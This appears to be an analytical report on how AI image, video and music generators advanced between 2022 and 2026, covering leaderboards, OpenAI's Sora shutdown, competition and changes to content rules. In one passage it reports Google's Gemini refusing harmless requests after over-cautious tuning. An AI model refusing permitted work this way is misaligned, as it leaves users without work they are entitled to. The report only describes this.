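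If image generators had reached a real limit, they would keep failing the same kinds of prompt in release after release, even on tests with plenty of room for improvement. The best generators show some evidence of this. No newer generator has matched Nano Banana Pro, released in late 2025, on GenOlympiad, and GPT Image 2 beat it by only about 4 points on GenExam. Much of OpenAI's progress in 2026 was therefore catching up with Google on this kind of task.

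GPT Image 2.5 overtook Nano Banana Pro on GenOlympiad after GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its prompts, with no change to the image model. This suggests that at least some of its earlier failures did not come from a fundamental limit on what image generators can draw. Scores on prompts that need calculation or planning will probably keep rising as language models improve and developers connect them more closely to image generators.

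Physics is more likely to be a lasting limit. OpenAI's four models, from GPT Image 1 to GPT Image 2.5, scored 5.1, 3.2, 6.1 and 8.1 in physics on GenOlympiad. FLUX.2 dev, an open model that is far weaker overall, scored 10.0, and even GPT-6 Astra's code scored only 25.6. Over the same OpenAI releases, however, the score for space and 3D rose from 1.3 to 18.4, even though rewriting prompts doesn't help with it. Four releases in about 17 months are too few to tell whether physics is a limit or just improving slowly.

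## Have video and music generation improved as fast?

Video and music generation seem to have improved at least as fast as image generation, though the evidence on video is thinner. In under four years, AI video went from blurry two-second clips to half-minute clips with speech. In one blind test, listeners did no better than chance at identifying AI music. Both started later, when researchers had already worked out many of the methods on images and text.

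### From two seconds to thirty

In March 2023 a Reddit user posted a video of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti, made with ModelScope, an open model from Alibaba. It consisted of ten silent two-second clips, and Smith's face changed shape as he ate. Eleven months later OpenAI previewed Sora with clips of street scenes and animals that looked close to real footage.

| Model | Date | Longest clip | Resolution | Sound |
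|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | March 2023 | 2 seconds | 256 × 256 | No |
| Sora (preview) | February 2024 | 60 seconds | 1080p | No |
| Veo 3 | May 2025 | 8 seconds | 720p at first | Yes |
| Sora 2 (app at launch) | September 2025 | 10 seconds | 720p | Yes |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | November 2026 | 15 seconds | up to 4K | Yes |

The minute-long clips in the preview were samples that OpenAI had picked. When the company opened Sora to paying customers in December 2024, it limited clips to 20 seconds. Google's Veo 3 made even shorter clips, but it generated the characters' voices and background noise along with the picture.

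By November 2026, AI video clips usually ran for 15 to 30 seconds and came with sound as standard, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). Kling 4.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, entered testing in September and makes 30 seconds of 4K video in one go, according to 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*.

The lead has changed hands quickly. In the January 2026 ranking from Arena (2026), the best models from Google and OpenAI were tied at 1370. The best Chinese model, from Alibaba, was 104 points behind, so it should have won about 35% of contests against either. By May, ByteDance was first with a rating of 1457, which gave it an expected win rate of 62% against Google's best model. The top ratings of Google and OpenAI had moved by only 2 points each, so a change in the rating scale probably doesn't explain the higher top rating. In mid-November, ByteDance's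 Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 were sixth and seventh on the same site, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

A second ranking allows a rough comparison with images. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* rated Sora 2 Pro, from September 2025, at 1072 and Seedance 2.0, from March 2026, at 1211. At those ratings, Seedance 2.0 would be expected to win 69% of votes against Sora 2 Pro. That is a gain of 139 points in six months, while the best image rating rose by 90 points in the first nine months of 2026. But 112 of those 139 points came with Seedance 2.0, as the best model released in the five months before it was only 27 points above Sora 2 Pro. The leaderboard also has no models from before September 2025, so it can't be used to measure how fast video improved between 2023 and 2025.

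Sound affects these votes. Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 led Seedance 2.0 by 84 points in Artificial Analysis' ranking of silent videos, but the two were tied when the videos had sound.

Smaller developers and open models have also caught up. Utopai X, a film company's model, ranked second on the site's text-to-video list in late September, according to 机器之心's *一家影视公司为什么能做出全球第二的视频模型* (2026). In June, the best open-weights model with sound would have won only about 21% of contests against the leaders. gen-ai.news reports that an open-weights model was in the top three by November.

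### Why video is harder

A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second contains 240 pictures, which have to be consistent with one another. A dog that passes behind a tree must come out with the same spots. OpenAI's own example of a failure by the first Sora was a person biting a cookie that had no bite mark afterwards. Even a model that got each frame right 99.9% of the time would spoil about one ten-second clip in five, if the errors were independent.

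Drawing the frames one at a time would make such errors much more common, so the model has to work on many of them together. Like Stable Diffusion 3, the first Sora was a diffusion model built on a transformer, but its patches covered time as well as space, so the model could use information from earlier and later moments when generating each patch. That helps keep a shirt the same color, but it takes a lot of computation. If every patch is compared with every other, a clip that is 50% longer needs 2.25 times as many comparisons.

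Google charges for video from Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash by units of output called tokens, and each second of 720p video uses 5,792 of them. A ten-second clip therefore uses about 58,000 tokens and costs about $0.70, according to TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), which repeats Google's price list. GPT Image 2.5, the top-rated image model in September, is listed at about $0.21 per picture. The clip costs more than three times as much as the picture, but each of its 240 frames costs only about a third of a cent. Neighboring frames are nearly identical, so compressing them together saves a lot.

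Users can also help with consistency by giving Omni 1.2 Flash up to six reference pictures of a character or object. They can extend a clip in stages to a total of 30 seconds.

Video generation is getting cheaper quickly. Omni 1.2 Flash costs 30% less than the previous version (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). In June, Artificial Analysis listed Google's Veo 3.1 at $24 a minute and xAI's Grok video model at $4.20. Veo scored only 16 points higher, so voters would have preferred it only slightly more often.

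### What became of the Sora app

OpenAI released Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, with an iPhone app for sharing and remixing short videos. Users could record their face and voice and let friends put them into scenes, a feature called cameos. The app had 100,000 downloads on its first day although it was invitation-only, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that it topped Apple's App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

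At launch, the Sora app put a visible watermark on its videos and was supposed to require a living person's consent before using their likeness. The rules were much looser for the dead and for fictional characters. OpenAI told film studios that Sora could use their characters unless the studios opted out, and within days users had filled the app with videos of SpongeBob and Pikachu and insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr.

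OpenAI then changed its rules several times in under three weeks. On October 3 Sam Altman promised character owners something closer to an opt-in system. On October 16 the company paused videos of King at his estate's request. On October 20 it announced stronger protections in a joint statement with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Bryan Cranston, whose face and voice had appeared in videos without his permission.

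None of these problems was hard to foresee, and OpenAI had been more careful with the first Sora. In February 2024 it gave access only to people testing for harms and to some artists and filmmakers, and it released the model to the public ten months later. By the time Sora 2 came out, Google had been selling video with sound for four months. Competition may have hurried OpenAI, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

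Adding the limits later partly worked because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and could quickly change what it would generate. The developer of an open-weights video model can't do that. But OpenAI couldn't recall videos that users had already copied to other sites, and the complaints that led to changes came from a famous family, the film industry and a star backed by a union, all of whom had much more influence than an ordinary person whose face appeared in a fake.

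*OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, quotes critics who argue that such policies change for business reasons, not because of harm. One of them, Sam Gregory of the human-rights group Witness, said that in six months Sora had made it normal for people to doubt what they see, whether it is a comedy clip or war footage.

The dispute over characters led to a deal in which Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters to Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. But Sora's downloads had already fallen 45% by January, according to Axios, and on March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. The Disney deal ended before any money was paid. The website and app were to close on April 26 and the service for developers on September 24, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

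In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), OpenAI mentioned growing demand for computing power and said the Sora team would move to research that would help robots. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) adds that the app was unprofitable and that OpenAI was preparing for a possible initial public offering. Neither explanation mentions harm. OpenAI had shared first place on Arena two months earlier, so the closure also shows that a leading developer may leave the field.

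### Songs from a prompt

Suno and Udio, the best-known music generators, turn a user's description of a song into a finished track, with sung lyrics if the user wants them. Earlier programs mostly wrote notes for people or instruments to play. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) calls the move from notes to audio a major technical leap.

The streaming service Deezer has run a program that detects AI-generated tracks since January 2025, and its announcements show how fast their number has grown. The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) gives the starting figure. Later figures come from Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025), survey release (2025) and *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), and from Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

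| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of all uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 10,000 | |
| September 2025 | over 30,000 | 28% |
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% |
| April 2026 | nearly 75,000 | 44% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

These figures imply that Deezer received roughly 77,000 other tracks a day in September 2025 and 95,000 in April 2026. The AI tracks added to human music and did not replace it. Growth may now be slowing, since Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* already gave the figure of nearly 90,000 in the summer.

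Few people listen to fully AI-generated tracks. They account for 1% to 3% of Deezer's streams, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, meaning that someone uploaded tracks and had bots play them to collect royalties. If the 85% still holds, people chose to play AI tracks in fewer than one in 200 streams. Deezer also holds that number down by keeping these tracks out of its recommendations and playlists. It sells its detection program to other companies, so it has a reason to stress the problem. The upload figures show how cheap music has become to make, but they are little evidence of its quality.

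### Can listeners tell?

Deezer often cites a survey in which 97% of people couldn't distinguish AI music from human music. In October 2025, the polling company Ipsos played two AI songs and one real one to 9,000 adults in eight countries. Only 3% passed, whereas guessing would have given a pass rate of 12.5% if passing meant labeling all three songs correctly. So at least one song probably misled people, and with only three songs, a different choice could have produced a very different result.

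*Echoes of Humanity* (2025) is a better test. Each listener heard one human song and one AI song and had to say which was which. The human songs came from a collection of independent artists' work gathered in 2019, before Suno existed, so they could not have included AI tracks. Listeners did no better than guessing when the songs were paired at random. They did better when the two songs were similar, presumably because differences in genre no longer distracted them from clues such as synthetic-sounding vocals.

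### How the three media compare

AI images went from novelty to hard to detect in about three years, from the public releases of 2022 to models released since 2025, whose images people identify only 54% of the time. Music took about two years, from Suno's release in 2023 to the listening test of 2025. Video is harder to date, and Arena ratings don't help because the voters never see real footage. Sora 2 and Veo 3 make 2025 a reasonable guess, about two years after the spaghetti video.

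The starting points are somewhat arbitrary. Image generation took a decade if we count from the Toronto model of 2015, but computers were already composing music in the 1950s. The tests also differ, because one involves judging a single picture at a time and the other involves choosing between two songs. Many pop recordings by humans also contain heavily processed voices, which makes them easier for AI to imitate.

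A picture or a three-minute song is a complete work, but a 30-second video clip is usually one piece of a longer film. The filmmaker still has to keep faces, rooms and voices consistent across dozens of clips, and viewers may notice a mismatch between two scenes even if each looks perfect alone.

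## Does competition set the pace of new releases?

Competition brought at least one major image model to market early, probably by about three weeks. It also gives companies a reason to keep spending on image generation, because a popular model can bring in millions of users. But rivals don't always hurry each other. OpenAI and Google have each gone more than seven months without releasing a model in response to a rival's better one, and in 2024 a dozen companies competed while the highest rating barely changed.

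### Who has led, and for how long

Seven models have held first place since April 2025, going by the Artificial Analysis ratings of September 29, 2026.

| Model | Company | Released | Rating | Points above previous leader | Time in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 1010 | 95 | 5 months |
| Seedream 4.0 | ByteDance | September 2025 | 1028 | 18 | 2 months |
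| Nano Banana Pro | Google | November 2025 | 1100 | 72 | 26 days |
| GPT Image 1.5 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 1105 | 5 | 2 months |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | February 2026 | 1124 | 19 | 2 months |
| GPT Image 2 | OpenAI | April 2026 | 1171 | 47 | 4½ months |
| GPT Image 2.5 | OpenAI | September 2026 | 1195 | 24 | still first on September 29 |

The six completed leads lasted a little under three months on average. Midjourney v6, the best model of 2023, kept its lead for eight.

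GPT Image 1.5's 5-point lead over Nano Banana Pro may not be real. Each rating has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the gap between two models has a margin of about 12 or 13. The 5-point lead is well within that margin, so the two models were effectively tied, and Google may have been ahead continuously from November to April. The leads of Seedream 4.0 and Nano Banana 2 are only slightly larger than the margin. Voters would prefer either of these models to the one it replaced only about 53% of the time.

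The list also uses recent votes to rank older models, so it may not match what people saw at the time. On the rival site Arena, OpenAI and Google traded first place by small margins in early 2026, according to The Next Web, until OpenAI's GPT Image 2 took a clear lead in April.

OpenAI has held first place since then, but in August xAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0 cut GPT Image 2's lead over its nearest competitor from 47 points to 18. OpenAI released GPT Image 2.5 in September and Images 2.6 in November. Google followed with Nano Banana 3 on December 8. *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images* (Alessio and Segaran, 2026) calls it the company's most precise image model. Images 2.6 and Nano Banana 3 are too new to appear in the September ratings.

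### The code red of December 2025

The best-documented case of one company hurrying another began with the first Nano Banana, which Google released in August 2025. People liked it mostly for editing their own photographs, which the table above doesn't measure. *Gemini overtakes ChatGPT on App Store* (Perez, 2025) reports that the Gemini app, which includes the model, gained 12.6 million downloads in the first half of September, compared with 8.7 million in all of August. Yet Nano Banana is rated 24 points below GPT Image 1 at making pictures from text, so it never led the table.

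Google said that Gemini's monthly users rose from 450 million in July to 650 million in October. Nano Banana, which commentators often credit, may be only one of the causes of growth over that period. The analytics company Appfigures estimates that the launch added 22 million downloads in its first four weeks, equal to about a ninth of the 200 million increase in monthly users. That estimate leaves out people who used Gemini on the web or already had the app, so the model's contribution was probably larger.

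ChatGPT was still well ahead, with more than 800 million users a week. *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that its website had 5.8 billion visits in November, over four times as many as Gemini's. But ChatGPT's visits had fallen slightly since October, while Gemini's had grown by 14%.

In the second half of November, Google released the language model Gemini 3 and, on November 20, the image generator Nano Banana Pro, which could put readable text and sensible diagrams into its pictures. Sam Altman warned OpenAI's staff of "rough vibes". On December 1 he declared a "code red" in a memo, which meant putting more people and computing power into improving ChatGPT (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

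OpenAI postponed advertising and AI agents for shopping and health, and stopped giving priority to Pulse, a service that writes personal briefings. OpenAI moved the resources to work on ChatGPT's behavior and, more urgently, image generation, according to The Decoder's *Altman memo*. As a result, customers got a new image model sooner. Advertising was supposed to help OpenAI break even by 2030, so the company was giving up income to respond to Google.

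GPT Image 1.5 came out on December 16, fifteen days after the memo and 26 days after Nano Banana Pro. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI releases new image model* that it made pictures up to four times as fast as its predecessor and allowed more precise edits. OpenAI had reportedly planned to release it in early January, according to *OpenAI continues on its ‘code red’ warpath with new image generation model*. If so, the code red moved the release forward by about three weeks. Two weeks is too short to build a leading image model, so this one must have been nearly finished when Altman sent his memo.

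OpenAI's executives disagreed somewhat about how much the code red mattered. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus* that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said it was meant to speed up improvement in chosen areas. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, said the language model GPT-5.2, released the week before GPT Image 1.5, had been in development for months. She said the code red hadn't directly determined its timing, though the extra resources had helped. Lightcap had reason to make the company sound energetic, and Simo had reason to keep a new product from sounding rushed.

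The code red was also less unusual than the headlines suggested. OpenAI had declared several before, according to Mark Chen, its chief research officer. "We do this when we want to have this focusing effort," he said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). One followed the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. According to Okemwa's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI has declared 'code red' multiple times this year*, Altman expected one or two a year "for a long time", each lasting six to eight weeks.

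Altman also said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than the company had feared. So OpenAI had changed its plans in response to expected losses, many of which hadn't happened. OpenAI's new image model brought it level with Google on the current ratings, but two months later Google released Nano Banana 2 and moved ahead again.

### What companies gain from a better image model

New image models attract more users to AI apps than new language models do. Across the launches covered in Nelson's *Image Model Updates Drive 6.5x More AI App Downloads*, image and video models added 6.5 times as many downloads as ordinary language models. This comparison leaves out DeepSeek's R1, a language model that added an estimated 28 million downloads after worldwide news coverage. Nelson argues this is because people can see at a glance what a new image model does and share the results, while a better chatbot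 answer is hard to show in a screenshot.

The estimates cover the 28 days after each launch and count only what exceeded the app's earlier level.

| Launch | Extra downloads | Extra spending in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's image feature, March 2025 | 12 million | $70 million |
| Gemini's Nano Banana, August 2025 | 22 million | $181,000 |
| Meta AI's video feed, Vibes | 2.6 million | close to nothing |

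Google got almost twice as many new downloads as OpenAI but earned less than 1% as much from them. OpenAI was already good at selling ChatGPT subscriptions. It expected nearly $10 billion from ChatGPT in 2025, or about $770 million every four weeks, so the $70 million is a substantial addition, though Apple and Google take a share. The download and app revenue figures are an analytics company's estimates, and they leave out subscriptions bought on the web.

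Google can afford to wait for revenue. It has nine products with more than a billion users each, and a former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that Google might make Gemini completely free, which could destroy OpenAI's subscription business. OpenAI was also hoping to raise another $100 billion from investors, who would have noticed if its users were leaving. A popular image generator from Google was therefore a bigger threat to OpenAI than the $181,000 suggests.

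Companies also want people to make a habit of opening their app. With Nano Banana 3, Gemini users can save a style with their own colors and fonts and apply it to later pictures by typing its name, as Inquisitr's *Google rolls out Nano Banana 3 image model with object-level editing* (2026) reports. A shop owner who has saved a style for posters would have to set it up again elsewhere, so a competitor needs to be noticeably better to win that customer.

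OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its users were making 4 billion images a week, up from more than 3 billion eight weeks earlier, although it also mentioned its coding product, Codex, when giving the later count. Google says that people have made more than 50 billion images with Nano Banana models since August 2025, an average of about three quarters of a billion a week. OpenAI's users would need about three months to make that many at their November rate. Google's current rate may be well above its average, so the gap between the two companies could be smaller than these figures suggest.

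### Newcomers catch up quickly

Starting late has not held large companies back much. Microsoft's first image model on the leaderboard, MAI Image 1, came out in November 2025 with a rating of 864. That was 236 points below Nano Banana Pro, so voters would have preferred Microsoft's picture about 20% of the time. By August 2026, MAI-Image-2.6 had reached 1148, only 23 points behind the leader, which gave it an expected 47% of the votes.

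xAI rose from 1020 in January 2026 to 1153 in August. Meta's only model on the leaderboard, Muse Image, entered in July at 1112, slightly above the best model of 2025. Each of these companies had plenty of money and could use years of published research, so their success doesn't mean that any start-up could do the same.

Canva, whose design software has hundreds of millions of users, released Craft, its first publicly available image model, in October 2026. It had already entered the field by buying the image company Leonardo.Ai in 2024. *Canva launches Craft* (Hale, 2026) reports that Canva trained the model on templates made by human designers. *Canva releases its first image generation model* (gen-ai.news, 2026) explains that Canva had relied partly on other companies' models, and that its own could cost less per picture and be easier to adapt to posters and presentations. Canva can benefit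 in these ways without ever having the best image generator.

These newcomers make a lead less valuable. A company that stays ahead for only a few months has little time to profit and has to start preparing the next model almost immediately.

### How far behind are open models?

In September 2026, the top open model was Qwen-Image-2.1, with a rating of 1035. It was ten months behind closed models, whose developers do not release the model files. Nano Banana Pro, a closed model, had passed that rating in November 2025.

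| Date | Best open model | Best closed model | Open model's expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (548) | DALL-E 2 (542) | 51% |
| End of 2023 | Stable Diffusion XL (677) | Midjourney v6 (874) | 24% |
| End of 2024 | FLUX.1 dev (841) | Imagen 3 (915) | 40% |
| End of 2025 | FLUX.2 dev (1000) | GPT Image 1.5 (1105) | 35% |
| September 2026 | Qwen-Image-2.1 (1035) | GPT Image 2.5 (1195) | 28% |

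Open models were level with closed ones in 2022, fell far behind in 2023 and mostly caught up in 2024, when closed models hardly improved. The gap has grown again since then, but the lag in months shows no clear trend. Since August 2024, each new best open model has reached a level that a closed model reached 5 to 14 months earlier.

Some of this delay is a business decision. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro is rated 1088, and the company released it two months before Qwen-Image-2.1 but kept the weights private. Black Forest Labs also charges for versions of FLUX.2 that score higher than the one it lets people download. Both companies could narrow the gap immediately by publishing the weights of their best models.

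Open models still put pressure on companies that sell closed ones. Once people can run a model on their own machines, a company can charge for a closed model only if it is better or more convenient, and the company has about a year before an open model catches up with what it sells now.

### Would the same models have come out anyway?

The code red is one of two cases in which a company appears to have changed a release date because of a rival. The other is Google's chatbot. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that "in a different world" the company would probably have launched it "a few months down the line", which suggests that Google had a few months less to prepare it because of ChatGPT. That case concerns a language model, though, and Pichai was recalling it almost three years later.

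There are also two cases in which a company fell behind and did not hurry to catch up. OpenAI released DALL-E 3 in September 2023, and Midjourney passed it by 98 points that December. By the end of 2024, Google's Imagen 3 was 139 points ahead of DALL-E 3. OpenAI didn't give ChatGPT a better image generator until March 2025. Google fell behind in April 2026, when GPT Image 2 took the lead by 47 points. Google released a cheaper, weaker model in June but didn't release Nano Banana 3 until December, more than seven months after losing first place.

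Late 2025 was probably different because Google threatened ChatGPT itself. Midjourney sold images, and its success in 2024 did little damage to OpenAI's main business. Nano Banana brought people to a competing chatbot just as Gemini 3 was beating OpenAI's models on many tests. This would explain why OpenAI ignored the gap with Midjourney for 15 months but answered Google in 26 days, though the theory is based on very few cases.

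The number of competitors doesn't predict progress well either. Twelve companies on the leaderboard released image models in 2024, the slowest year. About 25 did so in 2025, and about as many in the first nine months of 2026, when progress was much faster. More companies and faster progress go together in these figures, but the progress may have led to the increase in companies, because better methods make it easier to enter the market. The leaderboard may also have dropped some of the weaker models from 2024, so the count for that year may be too low.

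Shared research could produce a similar run of releases even if developers weren't reacting to each other. If the same methods become available to five companies at once, all five may finish improved models within a few months. Image developers have published many of their methods, and people take the rest with them when they change jobs. Goldman reports that dozens of leading OpenAI researchers had left for Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines by the end of 2025. But competition is partly responsible for these moves too, since rivals try to hire each other's staff.

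Faster development is another possible cause, because a company that can build models more quickly has less reason to wait between releases, whether or not it has a rival. Canva's first generation of models took more than two years to build, and the company can now train, test and launch a new one in as little as a month, according to Capital Brief. Cheaper computing, better tools and experience probably helped, but Canva hasn't said how much each contributed.

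Some releases may follow a plan. OpenAI released GPT Image 2 on April 21, 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0*, 2026), 126 days after GPT Image 1.5. GPT Image 2.5 followed 140 days later. OpenAI was behind Google before GPT Image 2 and ahead of everyone before GPT Image 2.5, yet it waited about as long each time. This looks more like a regular schedule than a series of emergency releases. Competition could still explain why the schedule is so short, and the next gap, before Images 2.6, was only 57 days.

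Without competition, new models would come out at the same pace only if companies spent as much on them when customers had nowhere else to go. Suppose a new model costs $50 million and would bring in $30 million from new subscribers. A company with no competitors would lose $20 million by building it. But if rivals would take $40 million of the company's existing business unless it built the model, building it would leave the company $20 million better off than doing nothing. Competition can therefore make it worthwhile to build models that nobody would build otherwise. Some models would be worth building anyway, perhaps including the one behind the $70 million that ChatGPT users spent in March and April 2025.

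Research would also have to continue as quickly with fewer teams trying different ideas. This might be possible if universities and companies in other fields did more research, but the companies that now compete own most of the computing power needed for the largest experiments.

Google's history makes it doubtful that the company releases its models as soon as they are ready. In May 2022 it withheld Imagen from the public because of the harm it might do, half a year before ChatGPT prompted a "code red" at Google. By contrast, Google made Nano Banana 3 available to all Gemini app users at launch. Google's safeguards have improved since 2022, and every picture from the new model carries a hidden watermark, so competition is only part of the reason for the wider release.

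If competition had shortened every gap between OpenAI's models by three weeks, a 126-day gap would have been 147 days without it, and the company would release about 2.5 models a year instead of 2.9. That difference is modest, but competition could have a far larger effect on how much companies invest, which can't be measured from the release dates that moved.

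## Have developers relaxed their image rules to keep up with rivals?

Developers allow much more in AI-generated images than they did in 2022, and competition is only part of the reason. Competition probably hurried OpenAI into opening DALL-E 2 to everyone in September 2022. It explains less about the company's bigger change in March 2025, when ChatGPT began drawing real public figures, because OpenAI was loosening its rules for text at about the same time. Meanwhile, the checks on individual pictures became more thorough, and OpenAI now adds a watermark developed by Google to its pictures.

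### How DALL-E 2 opened to everyone

OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in April 2022. In May it began adding up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). At that rate, admitting a million people would have taken at least 19 years. But on July 20, *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) promised invitations to a million people within weeks, and on September 28 the company dropped the waiting list. By then, 1.5 million people were making more than 2 million pictures a day, according to *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

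OpenAI's stated reason was better safeguards: months of real use, it said, had helped it build stronger filters against sexual and violent pictures and new ways to detect misuse (OpenAI, 2022). But Michigan Public (2022) reported in July that the waiting list also protected the company's servers, which officials feared would fail if too many people used the model at once, so safety was not the only reason for the delay.

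The timing also fits pressure from rivals. Midjourney had opened to the public in July, and Stable Diffusion came out on August 22, five weeks before OpenAI dropped its waitlist. One commenter quoted in *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (mjtsai, 2022) thought that DALL-E had already "missed the boat". Stable Diffusion had also weakened the safety case for waiting. Once anyone could download a similar model for free, keeping people out of DALL-E 2 prevented little harm and sent customers elsewhere. Better filters probably allowed OpenAI to drop the waitlist, but competition from Stable Diffusion was probably why it had to act quickly.

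OpenAI relaxed its rules on faces more gradually.

| Date | OpenAI's rule on realistic faces |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | Users may not share them |
| June 2022 | Users may share faces of people who don't exist |
| September 2022 | Users may upload and edit photographs of real people |
| October 2023 | DALL-E 3 refuses requests that name a public figure |
| March 2025 | ChatGPT draws adult public figures unless they opt out |

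Competition doesn't explain the June 2022 change well, because Google had announced Imagen but not released it, and neither Midjourney nor Stable Diffusion was open to everyone yet. OpenAI said it could now block attempts to depict public figures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces*. The September change is harder to judge. In July, OpenAI still rejected uploads with realistic faces to prevent deception, according to its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. It began accepting them in September, four weeks after Stable Diffusion's release, again citing better safeguards.

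OpenAI warned in its risk document for DALL-E 2 that even a harmless preview could lead others to invest more in the technology, according to a passage quoted in the AI Incident Database. Google had withheld Imagen because of harmful associations in its training data, and did not add an image generator to its chatbot until February 2024.

### What open release made permanent

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion's weights so that everyone could use and build on the model, and said it hoped people would do so ethically and legally. The license prohibited harmful uses, and the software came with a filter for explicit pictures, which users could remove.

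Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, a list of more than 5 billion web links to captioned pictures. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected led to child sexual abuse images. Outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them. The suspected entries were about one in 1.8 million, but Thiel considered his count too low, partly because many of the links no longer worked.

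It is unclear how much these pictures affected the model. Thiel thought they probably had some influence, but a model that has learned what children look like and what sexual images look like can combine the two without any such examples. Removing the illegal pictures from the data would therefore not have solved the whole problem.

LAION, the nonprofit that had compiled the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024, but nobody could do the same for the models. Thiel recommended that websites stop distributing any model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked added safeguards. Runway removed its official copy from the main site for sharing models in August 2024, almost two years after the model's release, but other people had copied it long before.

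Stability AI had already tried to make a safer version, Stable Diffusion 2, released on November 24, 2022. The company used an automatic filter to estimate how likely each training picture was to be explicit, and discarded every picture that scored above 10%. Emad Mostaque, its chief executive, argued that an open model shouldn't learn from both pictures of children and explicit images, because users could combine them.

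Many users were angry that the new model drew bodies badly and no longer imitated their favorite artists, although the loss of artists' styles came mostly from a new text encoder. Stability AI admitted that its filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people. Thirteen days after releasing the model, it released version 2.1, which it had trained further with a looser filter. The new filter removed images rated at least 98% likely to be sexually explicit, whereas the old threshold was 10%.

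Stability AI's own earlier model was enough competition to force this retreat, because the company had given it away and users could keep using it. The company explained the change in terms of picture quality, not free expression, and didn't claim that a better safeguard had made the strict filter unnecessary.

### Google's six months without people

Google's trouble came from a safeguard that worked badly. On February 1, 2024, it added image generation to the chatbot it soon renamed Gemini. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Second World War German uniforms, and Gemini was refusing some requests for pictures of white people. On February 22, Google stopped it from generating pictures of people.

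Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, said that Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for prompts where that made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than the company intended and was refusing harmless requests. Google let Gemini draw people again on August 28, starting with paying users. The company still barred realistic pictures of identifiable people and any pictures of children.

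For those six months, ChatGPT and Midjourney kept generating images of people. Google accepted a clear commercial disadvantage, so competition doesn't always prevent a long pause. But the fault had publicly embarrassed the company, and returning quickly with the same fault would also have hurt it. The case is therefore weaker evidence that a company would pause over a danger its customers never notice.

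The pause also showed that refusing too many requests could damage a product. Google had loosened its rules by August 2025, when people used the first Nano Banana mostly to edit their own photos.

### OpenAI's new rules in March 2025

On March 25, 2025, OpenAI added GPT-4o's built-in image generator to ChatGPT, with much looser rules. Joanne Jang, who led work on the model's behavior, explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was replacing blanket refusals in sensitive areas with rules aimed at preventing real-world harm. It didn't want to decide which public figures deserved protection, so it let people opt out of being drawn. It allowed hate symbols in educational or cultural settings, as long as the picture didn't endorse extremism, and kept stricter rules for children.

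Willison (2025) called the changes a notable relaxation and highlighted Jang's argument that employees of AI companies "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. OpenAI had applied the same view of free expression in February, when it rewrote the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, to put more emphasis on intellectual freedom. Politics may have partly influenced this view, since OpenAI depends on government goodwill and a US administration that accused technology companies of censorship had taken office in January.

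Better safeguards made narrower rules practical. In 2023, DALL-E 3 relied partly on ChatGPT's refusals and a program that screened prompts, but a prompt alone often doesn't show whether the picture will be harmful. A model that examines the finished picture can allow a cartoon of a president and block a realistic fake of the same person committing a crime. However, the new generator could also alter uploaded photographs, which OpenAI (2025) listed as a new risk.

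The main evidence that rivals put pressure on OpenAI is that xAI's Grok chatbot had been generating images of public figures since August 2024. But Google, a much bigger threat to ChatGPT, was stricter than OpenAI. ChatGPT's new image generator was also well ahead of earlier models, so it would probably have attracted plenty of users under the old rules. OpenAI relaxed its rules more because its view of expression had changed than because of rivals, and it felt able to do so because its monitoring had improved. Rivals may still have contributed by making strict rules look old-fashioned.

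Six months later, OpenAI again began with loose rules for Sora 2 and tightened them after complaints.

### What the 2026 system cards test

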